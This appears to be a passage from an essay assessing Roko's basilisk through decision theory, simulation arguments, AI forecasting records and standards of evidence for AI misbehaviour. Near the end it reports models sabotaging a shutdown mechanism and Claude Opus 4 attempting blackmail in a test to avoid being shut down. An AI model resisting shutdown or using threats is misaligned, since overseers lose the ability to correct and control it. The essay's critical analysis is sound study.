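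An AI might instead value revenge for its own sake. It would then punish people even without an incentive, and the difference between the two chances could be real. But this makes the claim about later treatment rather than prediction, and its supporters would need evidence that developers are likely to build an AI with those values. They could no longer argue that any sufficiently intelligent AI would reason its way to punishment, which is what makes the original argument seem hard to escape.

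### Could a rough idea of the AI be enough?

One LessWrong user who found the basilisk frightening replied that Yudkowsky asks for more knowledge than the threat requires. In the user's view, whether a superintelligent AI punishes people would depend only on a short chain of reasoning about threats and incentives, which people can follow because they already have in discussing the basilisk. Similarly, anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen, even though nobody can predict its exact moves.

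The arithmetic gives this reply some force. Newcomb's predictor needed only 50.05% accuracy because the prize was so large, and people might likewise need to predict an AI only slightly better than chance. Suppose the AI gains a million units of value from your help and loses ten by punishing you. It would then have reason to punish if a real threat made you more likely to help than a bluff would, even by just over one chance in 100,000. So the objection succeeds only if people's understanding of future AIs is not just poor but useless, or almost useless, for telling punishers from bluffers.

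The chess comparison helps show why it probably is. The rules of chess make a queen more useful than a pawn, and people have checked this in millions of games. The rough facts about the basilisk are that the AI is intelligent, prefers to exist sooner and understands threats. These are equally true of an AI that punishes and an AI that bluffs, and people don't have the details that would distinguish the two. If anything, the rough facts make bluffing more likely, because an AI that bluffs gets the same help without having to punish anyone.

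The frightened user saw part of this problem. An AI could work through the human version of the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind, conclude that it should punish, and then ignore that conclusion. The user replied that a functional reasoner couldn't dismiss its own reasoning so easily, but accepted that if the AI can discard the argument, people were wrong to think it sound. The threat therefore depends on a much more capable reasoner finding no flaw in an informal argument, and nobody can rule out that it would find one.

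None of this shows that the difference is exactly zero. According to a LessWrong commenter, someone asked Soares whether an AI could push the chance of worthwhile punishment below about 1 in 10²⁴, and Soares answered yes without qualification. The argument can't support that much confidence, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far greater than 1 in 10²⁴. A more reasonable conclusion is that the mechanism very probably fails, and that nobody has given a good reason to think any remaining difference favours complying.

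### How language models answer these questions

Researchers can ask current language models about Newcomb's problem, though they can't ask a future superintelligent AI. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which "your action provides evidence about the state of the world beyond its causal effect" (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, 2023). They found that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to favour the evidential answer over the causal one.

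According to Epoch AI, the question set, now called DTBench, has two parts. One has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what causal decision theory would recommend in a given case. The other has 130 questions about what the model itself favours, which have no correct answers. Models have little room left to improve on the first part. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, compared with 40% for random guessing.

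Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms the 2024 pattern in newer models, and adds that models agree with evidential decision theory more often when they have more computing time to think. The label "evidential" may be misleading, though, because the benchmark doesn't score functional decision theory separately. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, Mythos 5 concluded that functional and evidential decision theory agreed, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory agreed with causal decision theory, and it followed functional decision theory in 10 of those.

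Less formal tests suggest that these preferences can be shallow. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that seven leading models from early 2026, asked for their personal answers to Newcomb's problem, all took one box. When the prize fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. DeepSeek and Grok each calculated that taking one box was now worth about $990 and taking both about $1,010, but Grok still took one. The author warns that the wording may have influenced the answers and that a proper test would repeat each question thousands of times. An earlier post, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, mentions pilot tests in which models were less willing to cooperate with a twin than to take one box, although the two problems have much the same structure.

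*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for the question of rough knowledge. Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and each was told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models defected at 0% and cooperated fully once the score reached between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in 70% of its games, and less at higher scores until it stopped entirely.

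A single number was enough to make most of these models cooperate, without access to the other player's code. This gives some support to the idea that rough knowledge can sustain acausal cooperation. But Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. A player that cooperates because of a meaningless number will do so whatever the other player is like, so a purely selfish opponent could defect and take the larger payoff. This is Soares's problem of the insensitive guess, and researchers can measure it with experiments like this one.

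These results are weak evidence about whether a future AI would punish people. A model that takes one box has shown that it accepts one kind of reasoning about prediction, but the same reasoning can lead an agent to refuse blackmail or to conclude that attempting it would gain nothing. DTBench focuses on accurate predictions of a model's behaviour and on dealings with near-copies, whereas a human donor from 2010 is not a near-copy of any AI and can't predict one accurately. The models also had nothing at stake when they answered, and the reasons they gave may not be what produced their answers.

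Training can change the preferences as well. Anthropic notes an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, might push models towards causal decision theory. Researchers have since shown this can happen in a simplified setting. They trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, rewarding each attempt by how well it did against the others. Afterwards, it was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. A future AI's approach to threats may therefore depend on training choices its developers haven't made yet.

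## Checking the claim that you may be inside the AI's simulation

A future AI can't reach back in time to punish you, but it might be able to punish you if you are inside its simulation. Suppose it runs detailed simulations of people from the early 21st century. Each simulated person would remember a life like yours and see what you see now, so you might be one of them. In that case the AI already exists, today's date is simulated, and the AI can reward or punish you by ordinary cause and effect.

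The simulation claim explains how the AI could reach you, but not why it would reward or punish you. If you are simulated, the AI already exists, and nothing you do can make it arrive sooner. It might punish you to frighten the original person, who can't tell whether they are the original or a copy. But that threat would again depend on prediction, with the same doubts about whether the AI would follow through. The simulation argument avoids this dependence only if the AI has some other reason to reward or punish people, such as curiosity, entertainment or a wish for justice.

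### How many people are simulated?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard argument for taking this possibility seriously in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Bostrom assumed that a computer running the right program would have conscious experiences. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. A civilisation with such computers could easily run huge numbers of these "ancestor simulations". Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true:

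1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive long enough to gain this ability.
2. Almost none of those that gain it are interested in simulating their ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

The argument doesn't establish which one is true, and Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among them. Behind it is a formula for the fraction of people like us who are simulated:

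fraction simulated = (f × i × N) / (f × i × N + 1)

Here f is the fraction of civilisations that gain the ability, i is the fraction of those that are interested, and N is the average number of histories each interested civilisation simulates. Their product is the average number of simulated histories for each real one. The 1 stands for the real history, and the formula assumes that real and simulated histories contain about the same number of people.

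Suppose 10% of civilisations gain the ability to simulate histories, 1% of those are interested in doing so, and each interested one runs a million simulations. There are then 1,000 simulated histories for each real one, so the fraction simulated is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. But the 1% is a guess about civilisations nobody has met. If only one capable civilisation in 100 million is interested, the average drops to 0.001 simulated histories for each real one, and the fraction simulated drops to 0.001/1.001, or just under 0.1%.

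### What the simulators want

Even a 99.9% chance of being simulated gives you no reason to help build an AI. Simulators might be studying the causes of a war or playing a game set in 2026, and have no interest in your donations. An influence claim needs another factor, the share of simulated people like you whose simulators reward or punish this particular conduct. Multiplying the two gives the chance that you are in a simulation of the relevant kind:

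| Simulated histories per real one | Chance you are simulated | If 1% of simulations are about this conduct | If one in a million are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | About 1% | About one in a million |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | About one in 100,000 | About one in a billion |

Bostrom's argument includes no figure for this extra factor. It also leaves out simulators who would punish you for complying, and their number has to be weighed against the number of other simulators.

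A defender of the basilisk might reply that the share could be large, because an AI that wants to frighten people has a reason to simulate the moment of their decision billions of times. Short scenes with one person in them would take much less computation than whole histories. But the same is true for a simulator with any other purpose, and an AI that wants to frighten the original people could, once again, bluff instead of running the simulations.

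### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), by the philosopher Adam Elga, describes a case in which the simulation route does seem to work. Dr. Evil is on the moon, in a battlestation nobody can attack, and is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never misleads anyone, sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message, and the Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

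Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, but he can't tell whether he is the original, since the duplicate has the same memories. Elga argues that he should think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate. He therefore faces a 50% chance of torture if he refuses to surrender and none if he surrenders, so he should surrender.

The 50% comes from an indifference principle for self-locating belief (belief about who or when you are in the world). Under this principle, if you know that the world contains several people whose experiences you couldn't tell apart from your own, you should think yourself equally likely to be any of them. Bostrom's argument needs a similar principle to turn the fraction of people who are simulated into your own chance of being simulated.

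Elga supports the principle with a story about Al. While Al sleeps, researchers duplicate him and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate then wake up with identical experiences. The coin had no effect on the duplication, so if Al learned that he was the original, he should still give heads 10%. Elga claims he should also give heads 10% if he learned only that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. Both 10% figures can be right only if "Al and tails" and "duplicate and tails" are equally probable. Each must then be 45%, with 5% for each of the two heads cases, so Al should give 50% to being the original.

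The second claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knew beforehand that someone would wake with these memories, and so has learned nothing about the coin. They should still think there is a 10% chance that it landed heads, so they should be 90% sure that they are the duplicate, even though they remember Al's childhood.

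Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, replies that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because there are good reasons to give each slot a particular probability. The chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody can justify a precise number for it. Weatherson thinks the question of which duplicate you are is uncertain in the same way. Dr. Evil can treat the two possibilities alike, as symmetry requires, by giving each the same range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100%. When Al wakes, the coin's outcome has become tied to who he is, so his belief about the coin should become equally vague. Weatherson thinks Al's lack of a reason to change his 10% estimate doesn't give him a reason to keep it.

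Indifference also causes trouble when there are infinitely many duplicates. In one of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil makes endless copies of a woman called Morgan and wipes each copy's memory every 50 years, forever. Each copy has her copy number written on one leg and the number of wipes so far on the other, both in invisible ink. Morgan wants to know the probability that her copy number is at least as large as her wipe number. If her copy number is 57, only 58 wipe numbers are small enough and infinitely many are too large, so indifference gives a probability of zero, as it does for any other copy number. But if she starts from the wipe number, the same reasoning always gives a probability of one. She can avoid the contradiction only by giving up a very natural rule, that if a claim would have the same probability whatever a number turned out to be, it has that probability before you know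 the number. Weatherson considers this persuasive evidence against indifference but not a proof.

If Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil may surrender as a precaution, but Elga's argument does not show that he must. Either way, Dr. Evil has far more evidence to consider than someone reading about Roko's basilisk.

 

In "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief", Dr. Evil knows from a perfectly reliable source that a duplicate of him exists, what it has to do and what will happen if it doesn't. The reader has had no message from any AI, and the demand on the reader comes from a person guessing in a blog post what an AI might want.

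Elga's principle can't make up for this, because it only divides belief among people in the same possible world. It doesn't settle whether the world contains any simulated copies of you. Elga rejects as absurd the idea that you should think yourself equally likely to be any imaginable being with your experiences, since you would then have to think it as likely as not that you are a brain in a vat. He contrasts this with a story by the philosopher Hartry Field, in which a maintenance man dusting some brains in vats notices that their program is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". The man has good reason to wonder whether he is one of those brains, because he has seen the vats.

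Even Dr. Evil's reason to surrender depends on there being no other duplicates. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling the battlestation with brains that share his experiences and would be tortured if they surrendered. With 98 such brains, the chance of torture would be 98% if he surrendered and only 1% if he refused. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga admits to being uncomfortable with the fate of the Earth depending on such a race. The reader has no estimate of how many duplicates of each kind exist, and anyone who wants to act on a simulator's demand needs at least a rough one.

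### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) tried to draw practical advice from the simulation hypothesis without any message from the simulators. He starts from the sound premise that if some consequences of your actions would differ in a simulation, and you care about them, then even a modest chance of being simulated should have some influence on what you do.

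One of Hanson's examples is a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run for a single guest from the future. A simulated person there who wanted to go on living should keep the guest entertained and discourage anyone from leaving. They would have no reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation includes neither. Hanson accepts that you can't know your own situation in such detail, but argues that the likely kinds of simulation may, on average, push your decisions in the same direction. He therefore advises living more for today, caring less about others, being entertaining, taking part in pivotal events and keeping famous people interested in you.

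Almost every piece of this advice depends on a guess about what our descendants will enjoy. In an email exchange with Hanson, Hal Finney counted 21 "if"s in the essay and objected that such speculation depends on the simulators' motives. Mark Walker, also writing to Hanson, showed that the advice could easily reverse. If the simulators want to study unsuspecting people, and shut down simulations whose inhabitants catch on, then we should act as if we are not simulated. The advice to live for today is less speculative, since it requires only that many simulations end early, perhaps to save computing power.

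Hanson comes closest to saying that simulators should influence what we do now when discussing descendants who "play a moral God" and reward or punish people for how they lived. Hanson advises living in a way they would consider praiseworthy, but you would have to work out their morality for yourself. Nothing in the essay suggests that they would care whether you helped to build an AI.

### Manipulators inside simple theories

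Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a stranger argument in a 2016 blog post. It concerns the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, a mathematical rule for setting prior probabilities. The rule treats each theory as a computer program that prints out your observations, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth as much. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, and it depends on which kind of computer runs the programs. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses both of these well-known problems.

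Suppose an AI uses the universal prior to predict what its camera will see. The obvious program contains our laws of physics and directions for finding this one camera in the universe, which take many bits to specify. A rival program might describe a different universe, with very simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could realise that predictors elsewhere give weight to the program they live in. They could then produce data that match the camera's until an important decision, and change the data afterwards so that the AI's predictions favour the choice they want. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) argues that many programs will contain beings who have a motive to do this and can do it effectively.

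Whether the manipulators would succeed depends partly on whether their program is shorter than the obvious one. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains that they care only about decision-makers, so their program needs fewer directions to find the camera, but it has to include the laws of their own universe. If one program is 10 bits shorter than the other, it gets about 1,000 times the weight. Nobody has calculated the difference in length for a real case.

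Wyeth adds that the manipulators' universe would need to produce intelligent life fairly early and give it enormous computing power, and that this life would need to care a great deal about influencing other universes. The manipulators also can't see which part of their world the program prints out, though Christiano answers that they could write their message in many places at once. The theory also becomes less likely each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably can't be manipulated this way in practice.

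A person has less reason to worry than the AI in the example. Wyeth says the AI is vulnerable because the universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is part of the world. The prior gives a low probability to the predictor running inside a robot, which makes theories about interested outsiders look better than they should. People already know that anything making predictions about our universe is inside it. Christiano's argument also gives us no guess about what the manipulators would punish, and Wyeth notes that without one, fear of them couldn't affect our actions.

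An extremely capable predictor might be able to derive a particular demand from the simulation argument. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi describes an AI oracle that humanity consults about whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilisation or give in to its demands. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and calculates that most civilisations able to run such a simulation would have values closer to the aliens' than to ours. It therefore expects its simulators to reward surrender, and predicts that humanity's president will later regret going to war. The oracle can reach this conclusion only because it can survey the values of civilisations across many universes, which no human can do.

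Matolcsi believes that he is probably in a simulation, perhaps one that will end when he finishes writing. He still recommends doing nothing differently, because decisions matter far more if they are real. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that you are simulated, but your choice would do a million times more good if you are not. The real case then has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, compared with about 1 for the simulated case, so you should act almost entirely as if you are real.

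This argument works for someone who mainly wants to do good. Matolcsi admits to having no good answer for selfish people, and a reader who fears torture is worried about themselves. That reader can't disregard the simulated case as easily, but still has no evidence about which actions a simulator would punish.

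## Gathering evidence about a system nobody has built

Any claim that a real future AI gives you a reason to act depends on whether such a system will exist, what goals it will have, and how it will treat you for that act.

Roko's premise that a powerful AI will exist answers the question about existence. His premise that it will care about its own creation concerns what it wants. The other three premises, about records, punishment and whether helping gets you off, all concern treatment. The chance that the whole claim is true is

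P(it exists) × P(it has those wants, if it exists) × P(it treats you that way, if both are true).

Suppose a reader puts these at 20%, 10% and one in 10,000. The product is one in 500,000. After a year of startling progress in AI, the reader becomes 90% sure that the system will exist. The product rises to about one in 110,000, and even complete certainty about existence would raise it only to one in 100,000, the product of the other two factors. Evidence that the AI is coming also can't create a reason to comply where there was none, because it raises your chance of punishment in the same proportion whether you help or refuse.

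Evidence about when powerful AI will arrive also tells us a little about its likely motives. If it arrives within a few years, today's companies will probably have built it with methods like today's, so current models are a fair guide to its motives. They are a poor guide if it arrives in 2090 by some unknown method. But evidence about timing doesn't show that the AI would punish any particular person.

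### Trends and forecasts

Most of the good evidence is about whether such an AI will exist, and much of it consists of trends. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) name three trends with predictive value. Growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, investment shows what people with money at risk expect, and scaling laws describe how performance has improved fairly regularly as developers use more computing power and data. These trends support forecasts because people have measured the same quantities many times, but nobody has a similar series of measurements of how AIs treat people who declined to help build them.

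Forecasters combine trends with their own judgement, and some of their forecasts about AI have now come due. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
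| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

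Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel on both tests, but he still greatly underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. A good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

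The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Forecasts have been more accurate over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for one of cybersecurity. Todd says he made his own errors because AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. He often guessed halfway between the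 old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

Anyone who dismissed Roko's first premise because experts thought powerful AI was generations away therefore has more reason to take it seriously now. But the same record also gives us reason to be careful about inferring an AI's effects from its capabilities. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The effect on jobs remained uncertain even as test scores soared, so we can hardly use those scores to determine how an AI would treat a donor from 2010.

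Forecasts of more distant events have no such record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' central date was 2047.

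Readers often drop the assumption and quote 2050 as the year by which AGI has an even chance of arriving. For someone who holds exactly the median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

Small changes in definition also shift the forecast dates a lot. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even rewording the same definition can shift answers by 10 to 15 years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the central forecast for AGI on Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020, but by February 2026 it had moved to 2033. Metaculus's definition requires skill at robotics, which may make it too strict, but it doesn't require original scientific insight or the ability to work independently for long periods.

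So you can reasonably believe that a very capable AI is likely this century, though experts disagree widely about when. Expert judgement helps much less with the rest of an influence claim. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast of some event about whether a particular action would change that probability. To assess a threat, you need to know whether your action would change it.

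Better forecasters may not solve this. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how a particular party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. "If a powerful AI exists, will it punish people who held back?" is also a conditional question, and there are no past cases to score answers against.

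### What current models can show

Because researchers can't test a future AI's motives, they study how current models behave when lying, cheating or making threats would help achieve a goal. These experiments produce memorable stories, and readers tend to infer more from them than the results support.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine research on failures that people describe in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. They propose three levels of evidence, defined by what a result entitles researchers to claim:

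- Behavioural evidence concerns what a model does. In a given setting, scored in a given way, it does something at a certain rate.
- Functional evidence concerns what the behaviour leads to. It shows that the behaviour reliably causes some harm in realistic use, across different prompts and users. If the harm is to people, the study usually has to include people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence concerns why the behaviour happens. Researchers change the suspected cause, check that the behaviour changes as predicted, and rule out other explanations.

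The level of evidence a study needs depends on its claim, so it doesn't have to work through the levels in order. Behavioural evidence is enough to claim only that a model agrees with users' mistakes 30% of the time. Claims that a model intends to deceive or wants to survive need causal evidence, and Gupta and colleagues think they should be scaled back if it is missing.

In one shutdown experiment, some models sabotaged the mechanism for switching them off, even when the prompt told them to allow it. The researchers interpreted this as self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to finish their task. A desire to go on existing was therefore only one possible explanation for the sabotage.

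Measured rates of misalignment can be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model responses repeatedly, changing the AI judge and the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned. The share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and design, and it then gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. If a study finds a similar rate after training a model on sinister content, that content may not be the cause.

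One group, however, found good causal evidence about why several models refuse requests. The researchers identified a pattern in the models' internal activity that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general tests barely changed.

In a test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. This is behavioural evidence that a model of that kind can make such threats. A supporter of the basilisk needs to show that a different, much more powerful system would want to punish people for something they failed to do before it existed. That is a claim about motives, so it needs causal evidence and a reason to expect the same motives in the new system.

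A simple experiment could provide some evidence about how an AI would treat people who opposed it. Researchers would ask a model to assess thousands of loan applications that are identical except for one line. Some applicants would have campaigned against AI, some would have volunteered for an AI company, some would have campaigned against a new airport, and some would belong to a chess club. Including the airport campaigners would show whether the model penalises campaigners in general. A consistent penalty for opposing AI would be relevant behavioural evidence, and if banks using the model rejected more of these applicants as a result, it would be functional evidence too. To claim that the model resents its opponents, the researchers would have to find the cause of the penalty and alter it. The result would be more relevant to the basilisk than any mathematics test score, but it would apply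 mainly to similar systems making similar decisions.

### Theory and analogy

A theoretical argument can apply to systems that nobody has built, because it covers anything that fits a description. For example, money and computing power are useful for almost any long-term goal, so an AI that plans ahead may try to acquire them whatever its goal is. This gives people a reason to worry about powerful AIs without knowing exactly what goals those AIs will have. The conclusion is reliable only to the extent that the system people eventually build fits the description.

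The advantage of having more resources is also too general to establish which individuals an AI would harm, or whether it would care what they did in 2010. The most relevant theory is the decision theory of threats, which counts against the basilisk because an AI that bluffs gets the same help without using resources to punish anyone.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to state the support for a conclusion that rests mostly on arguments like these. Their paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, is for people who have to decide whether to train or deploy an advanced AI. Its main requirement is that every argument be "tethered" to fact, however uncertain the subject. When uncertainty is low, the tether can be a direct measurement of the system. When uncertainty is high, people may have to rely on structural and theoretical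 arguments, but those need tethers too.

The decision-maker also has to list the simplifications in the argument and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. They should check the conclusion against outside sources and explain any surprising disagreement. Finally, they should write down what they don't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company choosing an AI coding agent, and on the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where much more is uncertain. They found it workable in both cases, although they haven't yet run the tests they devised to check whether a decision-maker understands the case.

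The requirement about simplifications is especially useful for influence claims. The student who expects AI to take over translation may be assuming that it will improve steadily. This is false in detail, but uneven progress wouldn't change the choice of course. The story of Alice and Bob, by contrast, depends on Alice being able to read Bob's source code. If removing a simplification reverses the conclusion, the simplification is not true enough. A donor's list of things not understood would have to include how a superintelligent AI reasons about threats, which matters a great deal.

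Analogies are weaker evidence still, though they can suggest what to look for. An analogy supports a conclusion only if the two cases share the feature that produces the result. For example, someone might argue that an AI would punish people who didn't help build it, because governments punish people who evade military service. But governments do this largely because they will need soldiers again, whereas an AI that already exists doesn't need anyone to create it a second time.

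Gupta and colleagues cite a better analogy from Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, who compared research on scheming AIs with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers then credited their animals with human abilities on the basis of anecdotes. The two cases share the important feature, which is that people infer a mind like their own from a few striking episodes. But the comparison only identifies a mistake to check for, and doesn't show that any particular study has made it.

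### Singling out one hypothesis

People who make vivid claims about the future often skip a step in gathering evidence. In Yudkowsky's *Privileging the Hypothesis*, police in a town of a million people are investigating a murder with no witnesses or fingerprints. A detective says they have no idea who did it, but suggests considering Mortimer Q. Snodgrass of 128 Ordinary Lane because it could have been him.

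Yudkowsky calls this privileging the hypothesis. By naming Mortimer for no reason, the detective has skipped most of the investigation. Mortimer starts at odds of one to 999,999. A bit of evidence is an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds. Twenty doublings multiply the odds by about a million, so it takes about 20 bits to bring him to even odds. About 17 of those bits are needed to get him onto a shortlist of ten equally likely suspects, and only about three more to reach an even chance that he did it.

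Singling out Mortimer without good reason distorts how the police treat later evidence. Suppose three detectives each name a personal enemy, one with brown hair, one with black and one with blonde, and a witness then reports that the killer had brown hair. The police conclude that Mortimer, the brown-haired one, is the killer. But if half the town has brown hair, the report provides one bit of information, which raises the probability that Mortimer is the killer from one in a million to one in 500,000.

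Commenters under the essay pointed out that people often have good reason to start with one hypothesis. If an old tradition places Troy on a certain hill, archaeologists should dig there first. If somebody says that a red stove will burn your hand, you needn't give equal attention to the theory that touching it wins the lottery. The commenters are right, but both reports are evidence because somebody could have seen what they describe and passed it on, whereas nobody has seen a future AI punish a donor.

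A supporter of Roko could say that Roko didn't choose his hypothesis at random either. He started from an AI that wants to have existed sooner and reasoned his way to the people it would threaten. A sound argument of this sort would supply those first 17 bits, since it would explain why the AI punishes this group for this act rather than another group for something else. So whether it is fair to single out the basilisk depends on the reasoning behind it, which is weakest at the step from wanting help to carrying out the punishment.

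Yudkowsky also describes how people credit a favoured hypothesis with evidence that doesn't specifically support it. A creationist notes that biologists disagree about some detail of evolution, and concludes that perhaps God designed each species. But the biologists' doubts are about which natural explanation is right, and give no special support to a supernatural one. It would be the same mistake to argue that because experts badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, they may be wrong to dismiss the basilisk. Their errors are a good reason to be less certain about what future AIs will be able to do. But we should spread that uncertainty over everything an AI might do with its abilities, and assign very little of it to a specific punishment of a specific group.

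### Why a detailed threat seems more likely

Adding details to a prediction cannot make it more probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true. Yet people often judge a more detailed prediction to be more probable. In the best-known experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

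Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", in case the students had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake when they rated the two original statements.

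Professional forecasters also make the mistake of rating a detailed scenario as more likely than a broader event that includes it. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of whom analysed or predicted events for a living. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high. Students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

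The invasion may have reminded some forecasters of a route to a suspension that they had overlooked. If so, they had good reason to raise their estimate of the combined event, but they had equally good reason to raise their estimate of a suspension by any route, which should always be at least as high as the estimate of the combined event.

Motives have the same effect as causes. In another experiment, students ranked by likelihood the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One possible finding was that he had killed an employee, and some students saw a version that added the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police". Of the students who saw no motive, 23% ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of those who saw one. In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive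 tends to make an act seem likelier when it explains the act, is fairly probable on its own, and wouldn't have come to mind immediately.

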